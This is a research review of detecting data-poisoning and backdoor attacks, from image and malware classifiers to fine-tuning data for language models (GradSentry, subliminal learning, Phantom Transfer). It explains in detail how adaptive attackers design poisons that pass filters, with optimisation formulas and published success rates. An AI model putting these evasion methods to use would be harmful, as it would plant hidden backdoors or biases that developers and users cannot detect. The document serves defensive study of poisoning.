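On Tiny ImageNet, SAGE found 126 of 250 bullseye-polytope poisons and removed only 61 clean images. Attack success fell from 30 to 10 per cent (from six runs in 20 to two). If the runs were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in four. Accuracy rose slightly, from 61.5 to 61.7 per cent. EPIC did badly on all four measures. It discarded 40,036 of the 100,000 images, left the success rate at 30 per cent and lowered accuracy by almost six points.

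Clean-label backdoors also kept much of their effect when Han and colleagues tested SAGE against them. Each attack added a trigger to 10 per cent of one class. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that the retrained network put in the attacker's class. The comparison also includes FLARE, a detector that clusters samples by their activations in all layers of the network. The figures are percentages.

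| Defence | Narcissus | Wicked Oddities, patch | Wicked Oddities, overlay | Wicked Oddities, wave | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 90 | 94 | 94 | 95 |
| SAGE | 13 | 27 | 46 | 34 | 93–95 |
| Activation clustering | 4 | 89 | 94 | 94 | 90–95 |
| SPECTRE | 12 | 90 | 56 | 76 | 90–94 |
| Confusion training | 10 | 81 | 57 | 76 | 91–95 |
| FLARE | 5 | 7 | 10 | 7 | 46–55 |

The ranking of detectors depends heavily on the attack. Activation clustering nearly eliminated Narcissus but had no visible effect on Wicked Oddities. FLARE had the lowest attack success rates on Wicked Oddities, but its models misclassified about half of all clean images, which made them unusable. A model with that error rate would put 5 or 6 per cent of images from other classes in the attacker's class by ordinary error, so FLARE may well have removed most of the backdoor.

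SAGE kept accuracy high, but a backdoor that works on 13 to 46 per cent of inputs is still a serious problem, because an attacker who controls the input can often try another if one fails. Han and colleagues give no removal counts for the backdoor tests, so we can't tell whether SAGE missed many poisons or whether a few remaining ones were enough to make the backdoor work.

### Where two confirmed poisons would come from

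Han and colleagues took their two verified poisons from the ones they had planted, but a real defender has to find some first. If 1 per cent of the data is poison, a defender picking images at random has to examine 200 on average to find two. At the Tiny ImageNet share of 0.25 per cent, the average rises to 800. The figure of 22 verified images therefore understates the work, even if the defender recognises every poison.

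Human inspectors mostly miss poisoned images, at least when the label is correct. In the human study by Zeng and colleagues, three of the 48 labellers examined each set of 1,000 images, and nobody saw more than one set. The labellers' results depended on what the attack had changed.

| What the attack changes | Number of attacks | Share of poisons missed |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 1 | 8.3% |
| Label and image | 10 | 10.8% |
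| Image only | 5 | over 86% |

On image-only attacks, the labellers did barely better than guessing, since flagging a tenth of the images at random would miss 90 per cent of the poisons. This row is based on 15 people. If 1 per cent of the data were poisoned, an inspector with the labellers' miss rate on these attacks and their 9 per cent false-alarm rate would have to look at more than 1,400 images to catch two poisons, and would also flag about 130 clean ones.

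Han and colleagues accept that a quick look is not enough, and assume that a forensic expert examines each verified image closely. The expert could compare a suspect photograph with the original file, since even an invisible change alters the pixel values, but the original would have to come from someone other than the attacker.

*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) looks for poisons after an attack has succeeded. It starts from the input that the model got wrong and works back to the training samples responsible. It groups the samples by their effect on the model's parameters and makes the model unlearn one group at a time. If the model's loss on the wrong answer doesn't rise, it drops that group from the list of suspects, then regroups the remaining samples and repeats. For bullseye polytope on CIFAR-10, the loss was 0.61 before unlearning, 0.39 after the model unlearned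 a clean group and 8.81 after it unlearned a poisoned one.

Across all the attacks tested, including gradient matching, at least 98.4 per cent of the samples the method identified were poisons, and it found at least 96.8 per cent of the poisons. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) reports weaker results for the method on unbalanced training data. According to *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026), tracing methods that use stored gradients or retrieved documents don't apply to code-completion models, which provide neither.

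Shan and colleagues also tried Deep k-NN on gradient-matching poisons in CIFAR-10, and it found 54 per cent of them. In Han and colleagues' tests at the middle pixel limit, it found 8 per cent. The two experiments differ in several ways, and a detection rate from one is a poor guide to the other.

Tracing needs the exact input the attacker used, so it supplies confirmed poisons only after someone has noticed the attack's damage. By then the defender already has nearly all the poisons behind that incident. SAGE would be more useful for finding poisons in later data from the same source, or poisons aimed at a different target. Han and colleagues always took the verified poisons from the attack they were trying to detect, so it is an open question whether two poisons from one attack help to find those of another.

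The choice of clean images in the verified set also matters. With two clean images from every class, two verified poisons were enough to find most of the rest. When Han and colleagues picked the clean images without regard to class, it took about five poisons, and SAGE removed 1,500 to 2,200 clean images instead of about 200. However, their removal counts for the same pixel limit imply 350 to 500 in the balanced case, so the advantage of balancing may be smaller. Balancing across all 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet would take 400 verified clean images. Han and colleagues did not test what happens if one of the verified clean images is actually a poison.

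The evaluation of SAGE also did not include an adaptive attack, so its detection rates are for attackers who were not trying to avoid SAGE. The paper argues that designing poisons to look less like confirmed poisons or more like clean images is difficult for an attacker who doesn't know the extractor's parameters or which images the defender will verify. It concedes that such an attacker could still make the poisons differ more from one another, although this would weaken them somewhat.

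### Six defences on malware detectors

Evidence from outside image benchmarks is less encouraging. In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied programs that learn to recognise Windows malware from files labelled by antivirus engines. They chose 60 target files, half malware and half harmless, and added 100 slightly altered, mislabelled copies of each to the training data. They then trained eight malware detectors of very different designs. The table gives the share of targets misclassified, averaged over the eight detectors.

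| Source of the labels | No defence | Best of six defences | Worst of six defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 antivirus engines combined | 92.1% | 82.1% | 86.7% |
| One engine | 97.9% | 88.5% | 93.1% |

(The study's averages for the defences differ by up to about two points from what its own figures for each detector give.)

Five of the six defences were filters, including spectral signatures and a filter based on training loss. The sixth trains several models on separate parts of the data and combines their predictions by vote. Each filter removed the 5 per cent of examples in each class that it ranked most suspicious. The poisons made up 3.7 per cent of the training set, so a filter that ranked them first could have removed them all.

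In photographs, wrong labels are the errors that human inspectors catch best, but nobody can see at a glance that a program labelled "harmless" is malware. Yang, Wang and colleagues attribute the filters' failure to poisons that resemble normal files in each detector's feature space and lack the unusual loss or shared trigger that the filters are designed to detect. The study doesn't report how many poisons or clean files each filter removed, or how accurate the detectors were afterwards. The filters may have missed nearly all the poisons, or they may have removed most of them and left just enough for the attack to succeed.

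Accuracy tests would not have revealed the attack either. Before any defence was applied, the poisoned detectors' average score on clean files was at most 0.15 points below that of detectors trained on clean data. A hundred near-copies of the same program should be easier to spot than a hundred unrelated poisons. Yang, Wang and colleagues recommend searching for similar files and limiting how many of them enter the training set, but they did not test how well this works.

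## Attackers who know the detector, and whether a working poison must leave a trace

Most of the detection rates reported so far come from attacks designed without considering the detector. An attacker who considers it has an advantage, because researchers publish their detectors, often with the code. The attacker can run a detector on a draft set of poisons and redesign the ones it flags before releasing anything, so the defender sees only the final version.

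### Poisons that pass five filters

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, measured how much this helps. Their defender filters the data and then trains a linear classifier. They tested five filters, based on:

- distance from the class centre
- the same distance, measured only along the line between the two class centres
- training loss
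- distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour
- how badly a sample fits the few directions that hold most of the data's variation

Each filter removes 5 per cent of each class. The attacker adds poisons equal to 3 per cent of the clean data, and the same poisons have to work against every filter.

With the filters in place, the error in classifying Enron emails as spam or legitimate rose from 3 to 24 per cent, and the error on IMDB film reviews rose from 12 to 29 per cent. None of the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried got past the filters.

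Their attack uses a different method for each of two kinds of filter. Some filters react strongly to a handful of samples, and the attacker can fool these by putting the poisons close together. A group of six poisons in one spot has no distant neighbours, so the neighbour filter ignores it. The loss filter is also less likely to flag the group, because a model that fits one member fits them all and so gains more from doing so. Other filters, such as the one based on class centres, hardly change when 3 per cent of the data changes. For these, the attacker adds the filter's threshold to the optimisation problem:

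    choose P to maximise   L(ŵ; test set)

    with   |P| = 0.03 |C|   and   s(x, y) < τ   for every poison (x, y) in P

Here L is the finished model's average loss, s is the score the filter gives a sample, and τ is the threshold above which the filter removes it. Any solution passes the filter by construction.

Koh and colleagues proved that, for two common linear classifiers, crowding the poisons together needn't weaken the attack. If some set of poisons can bring the model to particular parameters, copies of just two points, one in each class, can do so with no more poisons in total. The proof assumes that the samples that pass the filter form a fixed, convex region, meaning that any point between two allowed points is also allowed. Deleting duplicates is a weak defence because the attacker can add a little noise to each copy. Stronger regularisation, which limits how much any one sample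 can move the model, can even help the attacker. Koh and colleagues attribute this to the model becoming less able to fit the few poisons.

These attacks were indiscriminate, and the experiments favoured the attacker, who knew the clean training data, the test set and the training procedure. The poisons only had to pass automatic filters. The experiments represented each email as a list of word counts, and a poisoned list might not correspond to any sentence a person would write.

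To adapt the constrained problem to a targeted attack, the attacker replaces the test set with the chosen target and keeps the limit on s. Koh and colleagues give the example of an attacker who wants a fake-news classifier to accept everything from one website. Changing a few predictions should take less poison than raising the error everywhere, which makes it easier to stay under a threshold.

The proof about two points doesn't carry over to deep networks, whose features change during training. Deep k-NN, a filter that compares labels instead of distances, can also withstand crowding if k is large enough. But the malware attack described earlier was targeted and used crowding, and it usually succeeded against all six defences.

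### Making poisons resemble clean data in feature space

Spectral signatures, SPECTRE and activation clustering all assume that, in a network trained on the suspect data, the poisons in a class have visibly different feature vectors from the clean samples. Researchers call this assumption latent separability.

Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, trained a network so that the assumption would fail. They added a second network D, which tries to tell from a feature vector h(x) whether the input x carries the trigger. The classifier f then minimises

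    ℓ(f(x), y) − λ ℓ_D(D(h(x)), b)

where b is 1 if x carries the trigger and 0 if it doesn't, ℓ_D is D's loss, and λ sets how much the disguise matters. The first term teaches the classifier its task, including the backdoor. The second rewards it for features that leave D guessing. D trains at the same time, so the classifier has to keep removing whatever difference D finds.

The trigger was a white square on 5 per cent of CIFAR-10's training images. Using features from an ordinary network, spectral signatures missed 54 of 2,241 poisons, and the backdoor worked 1.5 per cent of the time after retraining. Using features from the disguised network, the filter missed 1,050 poisons, and the backdoor worked 97.3 per cent of the time. This was little better than chance, since removing the same number of images from the poisoned class at random would have left about 1,200 poisons. With activation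 clustering, the backdoor worked after retraining 1.9 per cent of the time for the ordinary network and 96.2 per cent for the disguised one.

However, this attacker controls the training as well as the data. The filter worked on the same poisoned images when an ordinary network supplied the features. A defender can avoid this attack by training the feature extractor independently, rather than filtering a dataset with a model from the same supplier.

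That precaution doesn't help against the attack in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022), which changes only the training data. The attacker gives some of the images with the trigger the attacker's chosen label and leaves the correct labels on the rest. To fit both groups, a network has to combine the trigger with the other content of the picture, which keeps the poisons' feature vectors closer to those of ordinary images. The correctly labelled images also weaken the backdoor, so the attacker compensates by using faint, incomplete versions of the trigger in training and the full version at test time. The training versions vary from image to image, which also makes the poisons less likely to form a cluster.

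The table shows the trade-off on CIFAR-10 for a trigger blended into the whole image. The number of images with the attacker's label is always 150, and the last three columns are percentages.

| Correctly labelled images with the trigger | Attack success, no defence | Poisons removed by SPECTRE | Attack success after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.0 | 67.3 | 9.1 |
| 50 | 86.5 | 45.3 | 29.2 |
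| 100 | 83.9 | 37.1 | 37.9 |
| 150 | 76.5 | 6.9 | 69.0 |
| 200 | 74.1 | 0 | 78.2 |
| 300 | 65.6 | 0 | 57.9 |
| 450 | 56.5 | 0 | 62.8 |

The figures are averages of three runs, and the rises in success after filtering in the lower rows are probably noise. An ordinary blended trigger succeeded 89.0 per cent of the time, but SPECTRE removed 96.4 per cent of its poisons. Compared with this trigger, the hidden version with 150 correctly labelled images succeeded 12.5 percentage points less often before any defence and more than 60 points more often after it. A version with small patches succeeded 97.5 per cent of the time, and SPECTRE removed none of its poisons.

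When Qi and colleagues raised the number of poisons to 1,000, the network learned a strong response to the trigger despite the disguise, and detection improved. Even with few poisons, a boundary fitted with knowledge of which samples were poisoned still partly separated them from the clean ones. The 150 images that carry the attack also have wrong labels, which people are good at noticing, but an inspector would have to look at more than 300 images on average to find one.

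Hiding a trace weakens an attack more when the attack needs that trace to work. A separate cluster in feature space is mostly a side effect of how a network learns a trigger, so an attacker can remove it with little loss of effectiveness. In feature collision, the poison changes the prediction because it lies near the target, so moving it away makes the attack fail. Gradient matching does not produce a separate cluster.

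### A backdoor and a natural feature can look the same

Suppose a few hundred of the cats in an image collection are wearing hats. An attacker may have pasted the hats on so that a model trained on the collection will label any animal in a hat as a cat. Or the pictures may come from a website that specialises in cats in hats. The image files could be identical in both cases, and so could the models trained on them. A detector that examines only the files must then give the same result in both cases, so it either flags the website's harmless pictures or misses the attack.

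Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that nobody can detect backdoors without making assumptions about the data or the attack. As an example, they pasted computer-generated hats onto cats in ImageNet without changing any labels, and the trained model became more likely to predict "cat" for any picture with a hat. Triggers can also exist without an attacker. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet model predict "tennis ball", and adding antlers to a CIFAR-10 image makes "deer" more likely.

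Every existing defence therefore depends on some assumption, which an attacker can try to violate. Some methods assume that the trigger is small, but an attacker can use a larger one, such as a hat. Others assume that training on the poisons doesn't improve the model's performance on clean samples, but training on clean-label poisons can improve it.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption that is harder to violate, which is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature here is any property that an input either has or lacks. To measure its strength, let g(k) be the model's average output on samples with the feature when exactly k other samples with it are in the training set. The output is a number that is higher when the model favours the sample's given label. Then

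    strength at k  =  g(k + 1) − g(k)

is the effect of one more such sample. A working backdoor needs a low g(0), because a clean model ignores the trigger, and a high g(p), where p is the number of poisons. If the output rises from −4 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 500, each poison adds 0.02 on average, so the strength must be at least 0.02 somewhere along the way. The assumption is that, at a chosen point, the trigger's strength exceeds that of every other feature with equally many samples. If some natural feature were stronger, an attacker could use that as a better trigger without poisoning anything.

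The detector looks for the group of samples that most strengthen one another:

1. Train 100,000 models, each on a random half of the data.
2. For every sample, estimate how much the presence of each other sample raises the models' output on it.
3. Search for groups whose members raise one another's outputs the most. An exact search would take too long, so the detector repeats an approximate one from 1,000 random starts for each group size it tries.
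4. Remove the samples that turn up most often in these groups, usually 10 per cent of the data.

Khaddaj and colleagues tested eight backdoor settings on CIFAR-10. Without a defence, accuracy on images with the trigger was between 11 and 76 per cent. After they filtered the training data and retrained the model, it was within one percentage point of clean-image accuracy in every setting, but clean-image accuracy itself fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points.

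The assumption at first failed in one setting, where 5 per cent of the images were poisons with changed labels. A random half of that dataset held about 1,250 poisons, enough for the backdoor to work fully, so adding one more had no effect and the measured strength was close to zero. The assumption held when models were trained on random subsets of 30 per cent instead. Khaddaj and colleagues could diagnose the problem because they knew which samples were poisons. A defender would have to try several subset sizes without being able to check the result.

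All eight settings used a trigger. In a targeted attack without one, the poisons raise the model's output on a single input that isn't in the training set. Each poison may do little to raise the model's output on the others, in which case the search would have no group to find.

### A proof that effective poisoning is detectable

*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It proves that if an attack is effective, a statistical test can detect it, however much computing power the attacker has. The defender needs data from a source that was clean at some earlier time, and tests whether somebody has poisoned the source since.

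Their Conformal Separability Test compares a model trained on the clean data with one trained on the suspect data. For an input x, each model gives every possible label a p-value, which is roughly the share of reference samples whose own labels fit at least as badly as this label fits x. A label with a p-value of 0.02 fits worse than almost all of them. The test then takes three steps:

1. For each label, keep the smaller of the two models' p-values.
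2. Take the largest of these numbers.
3. Flag x if the result is no higher than a threshold ε, which means that the two models have no plausible label in common.

In the following example, the input is a stop sign with a sticker and ε is 0.05. Both suspect models have learned the backdoor, but one is more confident than the other.

| Label | Clean model | Confident suspect model | Smaller value | Hesitant suspect model | Smaller value |
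|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Speed limit | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Yield | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The largest of the smaller values is 0.03 for the confident model, so the test flags the sign. It is 0.30 for the hesitant model, so the sign passes even though "speed limit" is that model's top-scoring label.

The guarantee doesn't cover the hesitant model, because Esfandiari and colleagues define an effective attack more narrowly. At some threshold r, the clean data must rule out the attacker's label, and the poisoned data must rule out every other label. Much of the theorem follows from this definition, because the two sets of plausible labels then can't overlap, and so the test flags every such input when ε equals r.

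The other half of the guarantee limits false alarms. If the source is still clean and x is an ordinary input from it, each model labels x correctly with probability at least 1 − ε. If the two models' errors are independent, the test flags x with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)², or 9.75 per cent for ε = 0.05. Independence is doubtful because the two datasets usually overlap, but without it the limit rises only to 2ε, or 10 per cent. The test always flags inputs on which an attack is effective and rarely flags clean ones, so in this sense it does better than guessing.

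The theory covers attacks on classifiers in which the attacker alters existing samples and uses a trigger. It doesn't cover attacks that add new samples or count any wrong answer as a success. In experiments on CIFAR-10 with 1 per cent poison, the test missed at most 1.4 per cent of inputs with the trigger and wrongly flagged 1.6 per cent of clean ones. On German traffic signs, it missed between 1.4 and 14.3 per cent, depending on the threshold.

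Esfandiari and colleagues also tried gradient matching, an attack that has no trigger. They trained 100 pairs of clean and poisoned models, and the attack succeeded 35 per cent of the time. The test missed 9 per cent of the poisoned cases and raised false alarms in 3 per cent of the clean ones. If the 9 per cent refers only to successful attacks, the test missed about three.

These experiments scored held-out inputs rather than training samples. The test can flag an input whose answer has been changed by poisoning, but it doesn't identify the poisons. In a targeted attack, it can do this only if someone runs it on the target. Most defenders could therefore use it to check live inputs, but not to clean a dataset.

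The two results are compatible because they concern defenders with different information. Khaddaj and colleagues consider a defender who has only one dataset. Esfandiari and colleagues give the defender an earlier, clean version as well. If that version has no cats in hats and the new one has hundreds, the test can flag a dog in a hat because the two models classify it differently. The flag doesn't show whether an attacker added the cats or the source started to include a new website. The limit on false alarms assumes that a clean source keeps producing the same kind of data, so an innocent change in the source can push false alarms above that limit. If the cats in hats were already in the supposedly clean version, both models would classify the dog as a cat and the test wouldn't flag it. Esfandiari and colleagues leave open how much clean data the test needs.

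### What an attack might be unable to hide

Li and colleagues designed TraceGuard, the filter for image–text data whose removal rates appear in the previous section, by asking which properties an attacker can't suppress without weakening the attack. They argue that each poison can look normal by itself, but the poisons together must push the model towards the attacker's goal. Let J measure how strongly the finished model shows the attacker's behaviour, and let q be the poisons' share of the data. To a first approximation,

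    increase in J  =  R + q Σ I(z),   summed over the patterns z that the poisons share

A pattern may be a trigger or an association between two concepts. I(z) is the share of poisons that carry z, multiplied by how far their average gradient moves the model towards the attacker's goal. R covers everything that the approximation leaves out. If the attack needs J to rise by at least κ, and R alone can't achieve that, then

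    largest I(z)  ≥  (κ − |R|) / (q × number of patterns)

At least one pattern must therefore be common among the poisons, or the gradients of the poisons that carry it must reinforce one another, or both. If κ is 1, |R| is 0.2 and q is 1 per cent, a single pattern needs an I(z) of at least 80. If the attacker spreads the attack over 40 patterns, none needs an I(z) above 2, so the required trace can be very faint, though never zero.

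The defender can't calculate I(z) without knowing which samples are poisons, so TraceGuard uses six substitutes. Four measure whether samples with similar images also have similar texts. The other two measure how common a sample's phrases are and whether deleting a phrase makes the sample's text fit better with the texts of similar images. The derivation doesn't guarantee a link between these measurements and I(z), so Li and colleagues present it as a prediction to test.

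One test compared weak, medium and strong versions of five attacks without changing the number of poisons. Stronger attacks generally moved the poisons' measurements further from those of clean data. The similarity between each image and its text, a common measure of data quality, identified at most 13 per cent of the poisons at a false positive rate of 5 per cent. Disagreement between image neighbours and text neighbours identified 90 per cent for one attack and 75 per cent for another. But for a third attack, the best of the six measurements identified only 28 per cent.

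Li and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of TraceGuard. The attacker could reword the poisoned texts, alter the images so that their neighbours better matched those of the texts, or do both. BadCLIP++ and the Text-Guided Backdoor plant triggers, while MP-Nav teaches a model to mistake one concept for another. The figures are percentages, and the success rates are averages of three runs.

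| Attack | Change | Success without filter | Poisons found | Success after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP++ | None | 87.4 | 100 | 4.2 |
| BadCLIP++ | Four wordings | 87.3 | 100 | 9.0 |
| BadCLIP++ | Four wordings and images | 8.1 | 1 | 10.2 |
| MP-Nav | None | 94.3 | 100 | 0.7 |
| MP-Nav | Four wordings and images | 2.6 | 80 | 1.0 |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | None | 26.5 | 100 | 1.6 |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | Two wordings | 33.9 | 12.7 | 16.5 |

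BadCLIP++ fits the theory well, because once the attacker had hidden almost every poison, the attack failed even without a filter. The Text-Guided Backdoor doesn't fit. Using two wordings hid most of its poisons with no apparent drop in the attack's success, although success varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 19 points) that a moderate drop could have gone unnoticed.

The BadCLIP++ result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the attacker adjusted each image for only 40 steps from two starting points. A longer search might have found poisons that were both hidden and effective. Li and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that every successful disguise must weaken the attack.

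Tests with different amounts of poison raise a further problem for the theory. In the main BadCLIP++ test, TraceGuard found every poison, though its removal rates imply that poisons made up only about 0.3 per cent of the data. But when Li and colleagues resampled the data to vary that share, TraceGuard removed 10 per cent of the data each time and found none of the poisons at any of the four shares they tried between zero and 5 per cent.

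Adding more poison can make an attack harder to detect. When poisons from an attack called Concept-Guided Backdoor made up 10 per cent of the data, TraceGuard found all of them. When they made up 20 per cent, it found only 3 per cent of them, and the attack still succeeded 90 per cent of the time after filtering. TraceGuard links suspicious samples through phrases that are rare in the whole dataset, and a phrase that appears in a fifth of the texts may no longer count as rare.

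## Screening fine-tuning text for language models

A language model writes by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on a very large amount of general text, then fine-tune it by training it further on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. Each example usually pairs a prompt, such as a question, with a response. The response serves as the label, but it can be any text, so a defender has no short list of classes to check it against.

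Fine-tuning sets often contain a few thousand to tens of thousands of samples, many of them from volunteers, contractors or other language models. An attacker who supplies some of these samples may want to plant a backdoor, as in attacks on image models, so that a trigger in the prompt produces a chosen response. The attacker may also want to change the model's attitude to one subject without changing its other behavior.

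### What each check can detect

The simplest check counts words. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, compare how common each word w is in the suspect data with how common it is in a reference set:

    ratio(w) = f(w, suspect) / ( f(w, reference) + 1/N )

Here f is the share of all words that are w, and N is the size of the reference set. The term 1/N prevents division by zero. The defender removes every sample that contains a word with a ratio above some threshold. If an invented trigger word appears 500 times in a million words of suspect text and never in a million words of reference text, its ratio is 500, so it is easy to find. An ordinary word that the poisoned samples use 10 per cent more often than usual has a ratio of about 1.1, and a threshold low enough to catch it would remove most of the dataset. Counting words can therefore detect rare triggers, but not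 a trigger made of common words or a writing style.

The defender can also use a second language model to review each sample. Draganov and colleagues' basic reviewer reads up to 1,000 samples, lists any suspicious themes, and then checks every sample for them. Their informed reviewer instead gets a full description of the attack and its target. A reviewing model can catch what an attentive person would, such as harmful advice, open praise of the target or a response that doesn't fit its prompt. But it makes the final decision on each sample separately, so it will miss a pattern that shows up only across thousands of samples.

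In paraphrasing, a second model rewrites every response without trying to detect poison. This should destroy anything that depends on exact wording, but an association between two ideas can survive because the rewrite keeps the meaning. If the model rewrites only the responses, as in Draganov and colleagues' tests, any trigger in the prompts also stays in place.

Feature-space filters such as activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE work on text much as they do on images. They still rely on the poisoned examples being a minority that differs from the rest of the data.

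Gradient measures estimate how training on a sample would change the model, which depends on both the prompt and the response. They can therefore detect a sample whose words are all ordinary but whose response has a low probability under the model.

### GradSentry

GradSentry, a gradient filter that Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, published in May 2026, scores each sample by itself:

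1. Compute the sample's gradient for the model's output layer, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. This gradient is a large table of numbers, and GradSentry keeps an eighth of its rows and an eighth of its columns.
2. Find the table's 16 largest singular values, σ₁ to σ₁₆. Each one measures how much of the gradient lies along one of its main directions.
3. Calculate how evenly the gradient is spread over those directions:

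        H = − Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ / log 16,   where pⱼ = σⱼ / Σ σ

4. Plot the distribution of scores, find the peaks nearest 0 and 1, and remove every sample that scores above the lowest point between them. If there aren't two clear peaks, use a threshold of 0.7.

H is 0 when the whole gradient lies in a single direction and 1 when it is spread equally across all directions. For example, with four singular values instead of 16, the values 97, 1, 1 and 1 give a score of 0.12, and 40, 30, 20 and 10 give 0.92. Zhao and colleagues expect poisons to score high because each one must train the model on both the ordinary task and the link between the trigger and the attacker's response.

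They tested GradSentry by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B, an older open model, on four question-answering datasets of 3,401 to 5,000 samples, a tenth of which were poisons. The four triggers were rare words, a fixed sentence, words placed in several parts of the prompt, and a Bible-like style. Every poisoned response contained the same misleading addition, which sent the reader to a malicious link. Without a defence, the backdoors worked between 50 and 99.5 per cent of the time. GradSentry found every poison in all 16 combinations of dataset and trigger, and the backdoors then never worked. It also found every poison at poisoned shares from 1 to 90 per cent.

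On three datasets, GradSentry removed at most 27 of 4,500 clean samples, but on the fourth, WebQA, it removed roughly 250 to 300 of about 3,060. When Zhao and colleagues ran it on WebQA with no poison, it discarded 10.6 per cent of the data.

A filter could also stop the backdoors in this test without perfect recall (a true positive rate of 100 per cent). An earlier filter, GraCeFul, missed between 35 and 39 of the 340 poisons in WebQA, and the backdoors still failed completely.

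A simpler explanation for the poisons' high scores is that GradSentry may partly be detecting long responses. The output layer's gradient is a sum with one term for each token that counts towards the loss. If only the response counts, the gradient for a six-token response has at most six nonzero singular values, so its score can't exceed log 6 / log 16, or 0.65. Answers to factual questions are often that short, while every poison carried the extra text about a link. The study doesn't include a comparison with clean samples that have equally long responses, which would help to settle this.

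Zhao and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker, who surrounds the poison with ordinary text in both the prompt and the response to make its gradient look more normal. GradSentry still found every poison in all eight tests. However, the attacker had to keep the same trigger and misleading addition, and didn't search directly for poisons with low scores. Zhao and colleagues first conclude that any change that keeps the backdoor working must also keep its trace, but then limit this claim to the attacks they tried. They describe the direct search as a stronger attack and leave it for later work.

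### Poisons that read like ordinary contributions

Filters do much worse when the response contains nothing unusual. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (September 2026), Furukawa and Oprea mixed 100 poisons with 5,040 clean mathematics samples. The poisons make a fine-tuned model more likely to reveal questions that other people contributed, but each poison reads like a normal sample.

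They tried three detectors of unusual text, each on the prompts, the responses and the two together. They set each detector to flag 2 per cent of the samples, the true share of poison, which a real defender wouldn't know. Five of the nine combinations found no poison. The best combination, the CVDD detector applied to the responses, found 38 of the 98 distinct poisoned responses and wrongly flagged 65 clean ones. A reviewing model found four of the 98. Only 1.7 per cent of the samples it flagged were poisoned, so choosing samples at random would have worked about as well.

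One detector seems to do better, with a true positive rate of 40 per cent on the prompts, but it caught only two poisons out of five. Furukawa and Oprea removed duplicate texts before running the detectors, and their figures imply that the 100 poisons had only five distinct prompts. Counting repeated prompts before removing duplicates might have exposed more of the poison than any filter in the study, though clean contributors can also repeat prompts.

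### Subliminal learning

A model can acquire a trait from text that never mentions it. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) describes the usual experiment. A "teacher" model that prefers some animal, such as cats, continues number sequences. After training on these numbers, a "student" model also tends to name cats as its favourite animal.

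It happens most reliably when the teacher and the student come from the same original model. The teacher is then that model with slightly shifted parameters, and the shift slightly changes the probabilities of everything it writes, including numbers. A student that learns to imitate those probabilities tends to shift in the same direction. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues proved that if the two models start from the same parameters, one sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's output moves the student towards the teacher.

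*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes that students inherit the trait only sometimes, and lists the models in which researchers have found the effect, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and a few small open models. Egan and colleagues cite two studies in which the trait disappeared when the model's standing instructions differed between training and testing.

Subliminal learning is a serious problem for anyone who checks samples one by one, because no single sample has to contain anything wrong. Looking inside the model doesn't necessarily help either. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) compared the model's average internal activity and gradients on 512 samples from a dataset that carried a trait with those on 512 samples from a control dataset. When the teacher had acquired its trait through an instruction, neither comparison gave any useful sign of what the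 trait was.

### Phantom Transfer

The original effect is of limited use for poisoning other people's models because it largely disappears when the teacher and the student are unrelated. Phantom Transfer (Draganov et al., first published in February 2026 and since revised) works across different families of models. Its samples are short answers to everyday requests, such as "Madrid" in response to a prompt asking for the capital of Spain. After training on thousands of such samples, a model becomes strongly favourable to a subject that was kept out of the samples.

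Draganov and colleagues used four subjects (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin and the United Kingdom) and fine-tuned four models for each: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3 and OLMo-2. To measure success, they asked each model in 50 ways to name its favourite religion, leader or country, and counted how often it named the attacker's subject. Models they trained on clean data named it 0.25 per cent of the time on average.

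The researchers first checked their filters on a standard backdoor dataset, where both the word count and the basic reviewing model found 100 per cent of the poisons. On the Phantom Transfer samples, no filter found more than 5.8 per cent. The word count also flagged 3.6 per cent of a clean dataset, and the basic reviewing model flagged 7.8 per cent, so the detection rates on Phantom Transfer are about what false alarms would produce.

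The samples that the filters flagged show how little evidence of poisoning the text contained. The word-count filter flagged samples for features such as code formatting. The informed reviewer, looking for affection for Britain, removed a sample that gave tea and rain as examples of a liquid.

The table shows the average success rate over 16 training runs, one for each pairing of subject and model. As a control, Draganov and colleagues removed a tenth of the samples at random.

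| Defence | Poisons flagged, % | Attack success, % |
|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 10 | 56 |
| Word count, public dataset as reference | 4.1–5.1 | 52 |
| Word count, clean version of the same data as reference | 4.3–5.4 | 53 |
| Reviewing model, basic | 0.1–1.2 | 53 |
| Reviewing model, informed | 1.4–5.8 | 48 |
| Paraphrasing | – | 36 |

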